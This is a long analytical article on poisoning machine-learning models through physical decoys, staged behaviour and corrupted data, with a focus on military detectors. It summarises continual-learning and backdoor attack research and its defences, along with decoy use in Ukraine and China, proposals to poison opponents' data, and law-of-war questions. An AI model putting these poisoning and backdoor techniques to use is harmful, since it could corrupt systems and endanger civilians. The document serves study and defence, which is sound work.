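An attacker has an advantage when the honest data is unrelated to the false claim. Adding thousands of honest ratings about recipes or holidays had little effect because they did not correct what the language model had learned about the stock market. In the water plant, almost every honest reading reflected how level and flow are related, and to outweigh those readings the attacker often needed more poisoned data than there was training data. The face template started with only ten honest pictures, so ten accepted pictures from the attacker would make up half of it.

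The systems also differed in how they screened examples before learning from them. The face-recognition system stored only pictures that it already accepted as the owner, and the industrial detector learned only from readings that had not caused an alarm. These checks forced the attacker to move in small steps and predict how the model would respond to each one. By contrast, the simulated training process used the user's rating as the label and did not check whether it was sincere.

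This helps to explain why inside knowledge mattered so much in the attacks on face recognition and industrial sensors. An attacker who misjudges a step has a picture rejected or sets off an alarm, and may lose the chance to continue. The person rating a chatbot did not need to know the model's weights, and could try another prompt after a failed attempt.

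## Telling an attack from a real change

A system that has to follow real changes cannot ignore whatever looks new, and an attacker who stages a change exploits this. Like the centroid detector, more elaborate systems have difficulty telling staged changes from real ones.

Drift detectors are programs that monitor incoming data, or a model's error rate, and signal when the model needs an update. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that existing detectors measure how much new data differs from old data without examining what it contains. Staged data can therefore force an update when nothing real has changed. During a real change, staged examples that contradict it can delay the update or cancel it out. Staged examples can also waste the labelling budget because they look new and informative,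 and checking them takes an expert's time even if the expert recognises every one.

Isolated false examples look like noise, and ordinary filters may remove them. A consistent false pattern is harder to filter out because its examples agree with one another, just as examples of a real change do. Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to resist both kinds of false data. They assume that attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data, and consider equal amounts of honest and false data highly unlikely. These assumptions are reasonable for a busy website but not for a road that only one army uses, because that army produces all the traffic the system observes there.

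### What no setting of the update rule can guarantee

Hu and Duan studied the problem mathematically for regularization-based continual learning, a family of methods that limit catastrophic forgetting by penalising changes to the weights. With the batches of data numbered, the update rule from the beginning becomes

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\Big[\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big]$$

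Here $D_t$ is batch number $t$ (researchers call each batch a task), $n_t$ is the number of examples in it, and $\ell(w,z)$ is the error of a model with weights $w$ on one labelled example $z$. As before, the matrix $H_t$ sets how steep the penalty is for moving from the old weights, $w_{t-1}$, to the new ones, $w_t$.

The attacker changes a batch by adding a disturbance $\eta_t$ to its inputs and labels, with an average squared size of at most $M$. Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

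- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total, $T$, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed ceiling however long training lasts.
- It is unbounded if $M$ can grow at least as fast as $T$, and bounded if $M$ grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the disturbances have a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

A defence succeeds, in their terms, if the model's error eventually falls to that of the best possible model.

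| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Guarantee, if the operator checks each pair of batches |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Guarantee, with faster learning under a special choice of $H_t$ |

The top row describes staged behaviour best, and a small example is enough to prove it. Suppose the model estimates a single number, such as how many trucks use a road each night, and each batch contains one observation $y_t$. The rule then reduces to a weighted average:

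$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t),\qquad c_t=\frac{H_t}{1+H_t}$$

The number $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the old estimate. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every batch, the average error after $T$ batches is

$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-\Delta)$$

where $m_0$ is the error at the start. If the product of the $c$'s stays above zero, the model never fully corrects its starting error, even when nobody attacks. If the product shrinks to zero, the starting error disappears but the model ends up wrong by $\Delta$. No choice of $H_t$ avoids both.

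Suppose the true figure is ten trucks a night, the estimate starts at ten, $c$ is always 0.8, and the opponent adds three staged trips every night. The estimate reaches 12.7 after ten batches and 13.0 after twenty. A lasting rise in traffic from ten trucks to thirteen would produce the same estimates. Hu and Duan call this an "identifiability crisis". In their mathematics, the three extra trips are false by definition because the true value never changes. For the operator, the estimate becomes wrong only when the staging stops, as with the supply runs moved to the night.

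Noise without a consistent direction is less of a problem because it cancels out over many batches. Averaging $T$ batches reduces its variance by a factor of $T$ at best, so an attacker can defeat the averaging only by making the variance grow as fast as $T$. Few people staging behaviour on a road could sustain that growth.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that some systems are bad cases, and it covers only methods that use this update rule. In the proof, the attacker poisons every batch, but one who poisoned only a tenth of them would also count as frequent. Against that weaker attacker, an operator could estimate the traffic separately from each batch and take the median. If the estimates from clean batches follow a normal distribution around a fixed value, false estimates in a tenth of the batches can move the median by only about 0.14 standard deviations, however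 extreme they are.

A system that fails to converge can still be useful. In the example, the error stops growing at three trucks. The theorem also doesn't cover an operator who has other evidence about the trucks, such as a patrol's report that they were empty.

Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the model's current weights and the batch, and can alter both inputs and labels. A person in the field has none of these advantages. But the constant shift in the proof requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker only has to control what the system records, as an army does when it is alone on a road.

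### Comparing neighbouring batches

Rejecting any update that moves the weights unusually far is an obvious check against infrequent attacks, but it might also reject the correction that follows a successful one. Hu and Duan explain that the next clean batch after an attack also moves the weights a long way, because it is correcting the damage.

Their task-to-task check combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels. In general this takes several matrix calculations, but in the truck example with a constant $c$, their formula for the score simplifies to

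$$d_t=\frac{\big|(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big|}{1-c}=|x_t-x_{t-1}|$$

where $x_t=y_t+\eta_t$ is the number actually recorded. The score is simply the difference between the two latest batches. If it is far above its recent average, the operator discards both batches, since either could be the poisoned one, and returns to the version before them.

For a linear model, Hu and Duan prove that the expected squared error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned batches and $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of ever flagging an honest batch. If the number of poisoned batches doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many batches in total. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that the correct weights are the same for every batch, so it does not cover the drift that makes retraining necessary.

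The truck formula shows why that assumption matters. When the staged trips begin, the score jumps to three. Each later batch resembles the one before, so the score falls back to zero even though the trips continue. A real rise in traffic causes the same single jump. An opponent who adds one truck every few weeks may cause no noticeable jump.

An attacker who can add frequent but bounded noise does the most damage by concentrating it where the model is most sensitive, for example on a feature that few training examples show clearly. One defence increases the penalty for changes in the most vulnerable directions until the attacker gains nothing by choosing one of them over another. This speeds up learning under attack, but it does not help against a staged pattern that always pushes the model the same way.

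Hu and Duan tested the check on two public collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided 50,000 photographs into 100 batches of 500 and poisoned ten of the batches. The check flagged any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five, and it found every attack on both collections. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But the researchers had shuffled the photographs before dividing them, so all the unpoisoned batches were alike, and the experiments didn't test whether the check could tell an attack from a real change. The attack on CIFAR-100 was also crude, because it just added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image.

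The iCaRL method mixes stored older examples into each new batch. It resisted the ten shifted attacks better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Under constant noise, however, iCaRL did significantly worse than EWC.

### Making a model forget

An attacker may prefer to erase something the model has already learned. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on five tasks in turn, each of which was to read handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They then added noise to the fifth task's images, calculated to damage only the first task. With EWC, accuracy on the first task fell from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on the other four stayed between 93% and 97%. Random noise reduced accuracy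 on the first task only to 87%.

An operator who has deleted the old data cannot measure this loss and would see only good results on the new task. The attack was much less precise when each task was to tell a different pair of digits apart, because digits share many shapes and changing one task affected the others. The attacker also had access to the model and the training data for every task.

Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, compared two ways of making a model forget the first of five tasks by poisoning the data for the last two. One attack inserted images from the first task with false labels. The other, also called PACOL, kept the labels correct and slightly changed the pixels of the new images to push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as the false labels would. The table gives the accuracy on the first task when 3% of the later data was poisoned. Generative replay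 is a defence against forgetting in which a second model generates imitations of old examples for the first model to train on.

| Images and learning method | No attack | False labels | PACOL, attacker knows the model | PACOL, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, EWC | 63% | 41% | 58% | 62% |
| Rotated digits, generative replay | 93% | 22% | 85% | 88% |
| Pairs of digits, generative replay | 87% | 9% | 68% | 66% |
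| Pairs of house numbers, generative replay | 71% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Pairs of objects (CIFAR-10), generative replay | 78% | 72% | 76% | 76% |

False labels did far more damage than PACOL's images but were easier to find. They left the model scoring 9% on a choice between two digits, which means it had mostly learned to pick the wrong one. On a simple digit task with 1% of the data poisoned, a filter that removed the 5% of images furthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabelled images and only 8% of PACOL's. Another filter did better against PACOL on CIFAR-10, catching 58% of its images.

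Nobody can reproduce PACOL's pixel changes with paint. The attack with false labels has a closer physical equivalent, but it depends on the operator mistakenly storing a real tank as a "decoy".

### One bad batch

*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes all the attacks in the existing literature as aiming to cause forgetting, but poisoning can also make later learning harder. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, showed this with an attacker who controls one batch, knows nothing about the model or the other batches, and only applies ordinary image faults, such as blur, without changing the labels.

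In one experiment, a model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, and the researchers blurred every image of one class in the third pair. The model could then separate that pair by sharpness, without learning as much about what the objects looked like. By the end of training, accuracy on the earlier classes had fallen from 62% to 44%, and on the later ones from 64% to 50%. When a model learned all ten classes together, the same blurred images changed its accuracy on the other four pairs by less than one percentage point.

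The operator would probably not have noticed, because the images used to test a new batch usually come from that batch. They were blurred too, so the model scored well on them. But the attack required almost complete control of the affected classes, since blurring 80% of their images did much less damage than blurring all of them.

When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength of the penalty from 1 to 10, the harm only shifted from later tasks to earlier ones. The loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 points to 7.4, but the loss on earlier ones grew from 3.1 to 7.1. Keeping 2,000 clean older images worked much better and left accuracy on the other tasks almost unchanged, although the model still failed on the poisoned classes. The researchers warn that this result overstates the benefit of stored examples, because they ensured that all of them were clean.

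They also tested a check that compares the model's internal activity before and after each batch and restores the earlier version if the activity changes more than it did on a batch known to be clean. The check caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean batches. The test was harder than Hu and Duan's in one respect, because the clean batches contained different classes and the check had to tolerate some real novelty. But it didn't include a lasting change in how familiar objects look. A month of fog or a dirty lens could also blur a whole batch without an attacker, and restoring the earlier version would be sensible whether or not the blur came from an attack.

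### Changes during use

Models that adapt to each group of inputs as they process it leave even less time to judge whether a change is real. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), malicious images making up 5% of a group altered the adaptation that all the images in the group shared. This caused the attacker's chosen error on another user's image more than 92% of the time.

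In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that this attacker could see the model's current weights and other users' images. When they limited the attacker to the original weights and its own inputs, the methods proved "more robust than previously believed". Ignoring low-confidence inputs, averaging the weights over time, and occasionally restoring some of the original weights at random helped.

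The danger remains, however. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) caused errors on about 90% of images containing a trigger, while the model's other answers kept their usual proportions. They suggest that the trigger could be a real patch on an object. But the attacker must still submit digitally altered images in the same group as the victim's, which someone who can only stand in front of a camera cannot do.

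### An army repaints its vehicles

Suppose the opponent's trucks in the invented border region have always been green. In May, the cameras start recording trucks with brown and grey stripes, and by the end of June almost every truck has them. Annotators correctly label them all "truck". The opponent may have changed its camouflage for good, or it may plan to bring back green trucks once a detector trained on June's images is in service.

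If the operator trains only on recent images, the detector may forget green trucks without a single false label. A sudden repainting would probably raise an alarm in a check that compares batches, and one spread over six months might not, but neither result reveals how long the paint will stay. The question can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{staged}\mid E)}{P(\text{lasting}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{staged})}{P(\text{lasting})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{staged})}{P(E\mid\text{lasting})}$$

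$E$ is a piece of evidence. Photographs of striped trucks are about equally likely under both explanations, so the last fraction is close to 1. Another thousand photographs would therefore barely change the odds. The operator needs observations that are more likely under one explanation than the other.

| What to observe | More likely if the change is lasting | More likely if it is staged |
|---|---|---|
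| Places | Stripes also appear in rear depots and on roads with no known camera | Stripes appear mainly where the army expects cameras |
| Number of vehicles | Many different trucks | A few trucks that pass repeatedly |
| Material | Factory paint, including on new deliveries and spare parts | Washable paint, covers or removable panels |
| Activity | Striped trucks carry loads and do normal work | They drive about empty |
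| Timing | Repainting follows the seasons, deliveries or unit rotations | Colours change soon after a new detector enters service |
| Independent evidence | Orders, purchases and captured vehicles confirm a new standard | Green paint and untouched green trucks remain in reserve |

Suppose the operator begins with a 5% suspicion that the stripes are staged, or odds of 1 to 19. Analysts then find that 400 sightings come from only twelve trucks, which they judge five times as likely if the change is staged as if it is real. They also find stripes almost only near known cameras, which they judge four times as likely if the change is staged. If the two findings are independent, the odds become 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. They may well not be independent, because a small transport unit based near the cameras would explain both, and in that case the probability should be lower than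 51%.

The operator controls when new detectors are released, so it could run a stronger test by delaying one without announcing the delay. If the trucks are still repainted green on the original date, the army was probably reacting to the schedule. If they are repainted only after the delayed release, it may be reacting to the detector itself. But an army that doesn't know when new versions arrive can't time its repainting to them, so finding no connection between repainting and releases would do little to rule out an attack.

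A careful opponent can fake most of these signs by painting more trucks, including those in the depots, and sending them on real work. This makes the deception more expensive but harder to distinguish from a real change, because the army really does use striped trucks while the deception lasts. Real changes can be temporary too. An army that paints its vehicles white every winter and green every spring produces recurring drift, and in June it may not have decided what colour its trucks will be in September.

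The operator can avoid much of the harm without knowing whether the change is real or an attack, by keeping green trucks in both the training and the test images. This won't help if the army paints stripes only on its trucks, waits until the detector associates stripes with "truck", and then paints stripes on its tanks. The detector would need pictures of striped tanks to unlearn the association, and the cameras can't record any until the army has painted the tanks.

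## What is known from war and from public roads

Armies have fooled sensors and computers with decoys for more than half a century, and military writers in China and the United States have described plans to corrupt an opponent's training data. However, there appears to be no public case in which decoys or staged behaviour made a retrained model worse. These three grades of evidence are easy to confuse because the same inflatable gun could draw fire now, be part of a plan to mislead a future detector, or appear in the training data of a detector that has already got worse.

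### Decoys that worked at the time

In the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos as part of their campaign against North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". False signals could lead US forces to waste bombs, but the computers did not retrain on those signals.

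*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took the fakes for real targets, and Blue launched a night strike that seemed to wipe out Red's artillery. By firing, Blue gave away its own positions. When it began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

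This account does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers who relied on it, and much of it is based on the winning commander's explanation. It also does not cover what happened after the exercise. If Blue's developers later used the commander's explanation to label the recordings correctly, the decoys may have improved the targeting model.

Maurin cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian attacks on Ukraine. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including the Sting. At about $2,500, a Sting can cost less than the decoy it brings down, so the decoys may no longer be worth their cost to Russia.

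Russian forces also use decoys on the ground. UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from November, describes fake firing positions with mannequins, meant to distract drones that have machine vision. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, writes that the likely result is wasted ammunition. The tyres pictured on the wings of Russian aircraft in 2023 are an example of evasion rather than poisoning. RFE/RL reports that in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

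Maurin's best example is a radio deception that involved no AI. In January 2025, he radioed from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check, apparently with a prisoner. Maurin writes that he observed a human reaction, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

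### Plans to corrupt an opponent's data

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published a scheme for "counter-AI warfare" in May 2025. As Defense One describes it, the scheme has three targets and works best when an army attacks all of them at once. The last column of the table shows whether an attack on each target counts as poisoning.

| Target | Methods | Could it change the opponent's next model? |
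|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings or emitters that imitate another vehicle's appearance, radar signature, heat or engine vibration | Yes, if the opponent trains on the results |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs, logic tricks and interference with "reward" signals | Only if the system learns from those inputs or rewards |
| Computing power | Strikes on data centres and links, and electronic noise that ties up computers | It may delay retraining but teaches nothing false |

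The scheme groups disguised vehicles with corrupted training examples. Other Chinese analysts recommend manoeuvring unexpectedly, so that the patterns an opponent's systems have learned no longer hold. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and inserting backdoors among possible attacks. The Chinese military also expects to be a target, and has issued rules on how its units collect, label and track data. These sources are good evidence of interest in poisoning, but a newspaper series and a list of techniques do not establish that anyone has carried it out.

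American proposals go back at least to 2022, when an article from the U.S. Naval Institute argued that opponents were already training recognition systems on pictures of US ships at sea and in port. If such a system had learned that warships are grey and container ships are other colours, a repainted destroyer might pass for a container ship. The article urged the United States to begin deceiving these systems in peacetime, while opponents are still collecting pictures.

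An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, suggests that an army could spoil an opponent's training data without decoys by adding the telltale flaws of AI-generated fakes to its own genuine radio signals. An opponent training a detector of fakes would then have few clean examples of real signals, and the detector might learn to treat the flaws as a normal part of them.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the law-of-war blog Articles of War, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues for using poisoning as a weapon. He proposes covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. His main argument is that poisoning is relatively cheap, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. An opponent that stops trusting its AI may go back to slower human decisions, and one that keeps using it will make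 more mistakes.

These benefits are hard to get together, because poison that stays hidden leaves the opponent's trust intact, while an opponent who becomes suspicious has a reason to inspect its data. Conti also accepts that China and Russia are developing defences, and that the United States is especially exposed to retaliation because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He thinks using an engineer inside the opponent's programme is the approach most likely to succeed, though also the riskiest. Camouflage and decoys have only a secondary role in his plan, so it offers little support for the idea that an army could achieve the same result by using them in the field.

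### How quickly battlefield models change

Ukraine has plenty of battlefield footage for retraining its models. Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that in March 2026 the country opened a portal giving allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage, with over five terabytes added every day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies train models in a second secure environment. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies may use the Avengers Labs platform.

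It is much less clear how often the models themselves change. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said in 2025 that its verified dataset was updated daily, but the detector on a drone can stay the same for months while the dataset grows. CSIS describes models that are retrained quickly and need continuous data from the field, but it doesn't say how often they are retrained. According to ThePrint, the ministry has declined to provide information about the Avengers system. When RFE/RL asked about Russia's striped trucks, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, said his side was continuously adapting but would not discuss specifics.

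Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of the striped vehicles, and that Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirling black-and-white paint had already appeared. The new paint suggests that the Russian side is experimenting, but it does not show whether the Ukrainian detector had learned to recognise the stripes by then.

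The best published figures for retraining speed come from American suppliers, who claim that retraining takes days for underwater mine detection and hours for the Aegis radar. These figures show how quickly a system can be retrained when its operators hurry, so we can't infer Ukraine's retraining schedule from them.

It is also unknown whether Ukraine labels decoys separately. The ministry says that the Brave1 Dataroom holds visual and heat images of many types of aerial target, especially the Shahed attack drone, but does not mention decoys. CSIS reports that AI software can counter decoys that fool the human eye, which suggests that some developers have examples of decoys to train it on.

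The right label depends partly on what the model is for. A crew with plenty of $2,500 interceptors may want its detector to report every drone that looks like a Shahed, whereas a crew with a few expensive missiles needs to separate armed drones from decoys. Pictures labelled only "Shahed-type" may be adequate training data for the first crew, but the labels leave out the distinction the second crew needs.

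CSIS adds that companies also train on footage from their own battlefield operations and on pictures from social media. An army has some control over which photographs of its vehicles circulate online, so photographs of a disguised vehicle could end up in a training set even if no Ukrainian camera had filmed it.

### No documented case of a damaged model

To document poisoning by decoys, someone would need to compare the model's performance on the same test images before and after retraining, trace the new errors to particular recordings, and establish that the attacker had staged the recorded scenes. An operator might have all this evidence but would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The attacker usually sees neither version of the model. The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

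*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning. None involves a battlefield or a physical sensor. Two were demonstrations by researchers, one on Wikipedia and web image collections and the other on a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the closest of the four to staged behaviour. Tay learned from its conversations, and a coordinated group of users fed it racist and offensive messages. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. The users needed no access to stored data. But Microsoft never disclosed the exact weakness they exploited, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage came from changes to the model.

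In the remaining case, the Russian-linked Pravda network created more than 180 fraudulent news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that the operation poisoned AI training data, citing chatbots that gave no warning about the network's content. This is good evidence that false material was available for collection. But the evidence includes no comparison with earlier versions of the chatbots, and some chatbots also search the web while answering, so it does not establish that training made any of them worse.

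According to a July opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), it was unclear whether the US defence department had already encountered poisoning in its own models. The article was about planted online content, which outsiders can study more easily than footage from a military drone.

### The record on public roads

Cars with automated driving travel among millions of people who could place an object or stage a manoeuvre in front of them. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, reviewed the published attacks and sorted them by how close they came to a real road:

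- **Level I:** the attack works on a type of AI used in vehicles, but on an unrelated task such as detecting faces.
- **Level II:** it works on a driving task, such as recognising traffic signs.
- **Level III:** it works in a vehicle or on a similar test platform.
- **Level IV:** a vehicle on the road has been affected.

The review's selection of poisoning and backdoor attacks has six entries. Five are at level II, including a backdoor in a traffic-control system that could cause a jam. In the sixth, at level III, researchers used a trigger to make a small test vehicle detect its lane wrongly. At level IV, the review found "no known incidents of poisoning attacks from media or prior research".

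No later incident seems to have changed that result. Hershkovitz's list contains no road vehicles, but it has only four selected cases and is not a survey of traffic. Newer attacks on driving models, such as *BadDreamer* and the coordinated overtaking studied by Chen and colleagues, used edited recordings or simulation.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues think it unlikely that a model with badly reduced performance would reach production, because testing should catch it. They consider backdoors more serious because these are easier to overlook.

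If poisoning did cause a crash, investigators might not recognise it. They work from the scene, witness interviews and the vehicle's recordings, and often need the manufacturer's help to read the data. But the cause would lie in training examples that the manufacturer had collected months earlier, perhaps from other cars. European rules require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in service. This could reveal that a new software version performs worse, but somebody would still have to examine its training data to find out why. According to the review, people generally assume that real incidents with vision systems are accidents. They are probably right in most cases, but the assumption means that few people are looking for poisoning.

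### When deception is lawful

The law of war allows armies to deceive each other. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses and gives as examples "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy, which means leading the opponent to believe that the law protects somebody or something, intending to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender or posing as a civilian in order to attack is perfidy. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross, even if nobody is hurt.

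The line therefore depends on what the deception imitates and how the army uses it.

| What the army does | What the opponent's model may learn | Position under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Puts out inflatable tanks | Cheap imitations are tanks | Lawful ruse |
| Paints its trucks with stripes | Stripes mean "truck" | Lawful ruse |
| Carries fighters to an ambush in plain civilian vans | Civilian vans are military | Perfidy if the disguise is used to kill, injure or capture |
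| Marks an ammunition truck with a red cross | Red crosses do not indicate medical vehicles | Unlawful misuse of the emblem, and possibly perfidy |

Machine learning makes the rule harder to apply, because Article 37 concerns what an opponent believes. A detector may learn to ignore vehicles with a certain marking, but it has no beliefs, unlike the commander who relies on it. It is unclear from the text whether misleading the detector is enough.

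Another open question is who bears an attacker's legal duties when one side's deception makes the other side's weapon hit the wrong thing. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) proposes that this should depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?*, the article covers poisoning as well as evasion. Under this test, an army that hides its tanks from a detector has probably not attacked anyone. But an army that teaches the detector to treat buses as troop carriers could foresee that somebody would fire on a bus, and might be held responsible as if it had carried out the attack itself. Article 57 would still require the side firing the weapon to do everything feasible to verify its target.

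These rules apply once an armed conflict exists. Samuel White, a legal researcher in Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the larger gap in the law is before a conflict begins, since states can poison data in peacetime to affect a later war. He suggests relying on the Martens Clause, a long-standing principle that basic humanitarian standards still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. White acknowledges that many lawyers think the clause also applies only in armed conflict.

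White also separates poisoning, which he treats as a cyber operation, from physical tricks against AI, which he compares to camouflage. Physical poisoning does not fit this division, because the same coat of paint can camouflage an object and also poison a system that learns from it.

### What false distinctions can do to civilians

An army that disguises its vehicles as civilian ones can endanger civilians even when the opponent labels every picture correctly. Suppose the army moves ammunition in white vans, and annotators who know this label those vans "military". The next detector trained on these labels will be more likely to report white vans as military, though most belong to civilians. Correctly labelled decoys can make a detector dismiss real tanks through the same mechanism, but mistaking a civilian van for a military one makes an attack more likely.

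On roads that soldiers and civilians share, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 20 military and 1,000 civilian trucks pass in a day, a detector that finds 18 of the military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones will raise 28 alarms, 10 of them false. If retraining raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, there will be 68 alarms, 50 of them false. The share of trucks that the detector classifies correctly falls only from 98.8% to 94.9%, so someone who saw only this figure might not be very concerned.

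Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy similarly told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses must not generalise to school buses. Ukraine's striped-truck problem arose on public roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike. That person can reject a false alarm, but more false alarms leave less time to check each one. This safeguard will also weaken if weapons need less human input. Models trained on Avengers data can already support drones that search a defined area for targets on their own, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*.

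Mannequins could create a different danger if annotators mistake them for soldiers, because a model may then learn that a motionless human figure in a trench is a target. Real people who lie motionless in trenches are often wounded, and the law forbids attacking soldiers too badly wounded to fight.

Poor data can harm civilians without any deception. In a paper described by Defense One (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argued that adapting commercial AI models for military use would make civilians more likely to become targets because of bad data. They added that opponents could easily game such tools. After a mistaken strike, it may be very hard to tell whether deception or ordinary bad data caused it. Conti expects states to exploit this uncertainty, and warns in Articles of War that an opponent whose corrupted AI kills civilians may blame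 the United States.

He recommends poisoning only military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. An agent inside a laboratory might manage that, but an army that stages a scene outdoors cannot choose who records it. Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data as a military strategy could have profound implications for civilian uses of data. One reason, given in White's article, is that civilian and military organisations share and reuse the same datasets. If an army sends empty trucks along a road every night to mislead a military model, a relief agency that plans deliveries from the same satellite pictures may conclude that the road is safe and open.

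## Which laboratory assumptions hold in the field

No field case of physical poisoning has been documented, so most of the argument for taking it seriously comes from laboratory experiments. Their results apply to decoys and staged behaviour only if an attacker in the field has what the experimenters had. In most experiments, the attacker set the labels, controlled a large share of the training data and got the poisoned data into training unaltered. The attacker often also knew the model and when its operator would retrain it, and could measure the result.

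Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems. They found that every attack they examined was possible in some systems, but researchers often assume too much access. For instance, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not reach their training data. But someone whose cameras film a public road could truthfully give that answer and still collect pictures of decoys.

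### Who sets the labels

Some of the highest success rates come from attackers who supplied the labels. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) made detectors overlook people near a blue T-shirt that cost about $3.50. The average success rate against three common detectors was above 98% in nearly all conditions. But the attacker was a supplier who gave the developer annotated images. An army cannot supply its opponent with annotated images, and few annotators would leave a person unmarked because of a blue shirt.

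An attacker without access to the files can still cause wrong labels by deceiving the annotator, but only labels that an observer would believe, such as "tank" for an inflatable decoy.

Annotators can also mislabel an object by overlooking it, because a detector normally learns to treat everything outside the annotator's boxes as background. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that making an object disappear is therefore a special case of misclassification, with "background" as the wrong class. If an annotator misses a real tank under a net, the detector learns to treat that net and whatever shows through it as background. The attacker gains from this only if the same net later covers tanks that the detector would otherwise have found.

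A model that labels its own data can mislabel it without human help, but the decoy or disguise first has to fool the current version. This is harder with video than with single pictures. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, considers a pattern that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames. The detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. A program that labels each frame separately would store 99 wrong labels for every correct one, but a program that tracks the vehicle between frames could use the correct label to fix the others.

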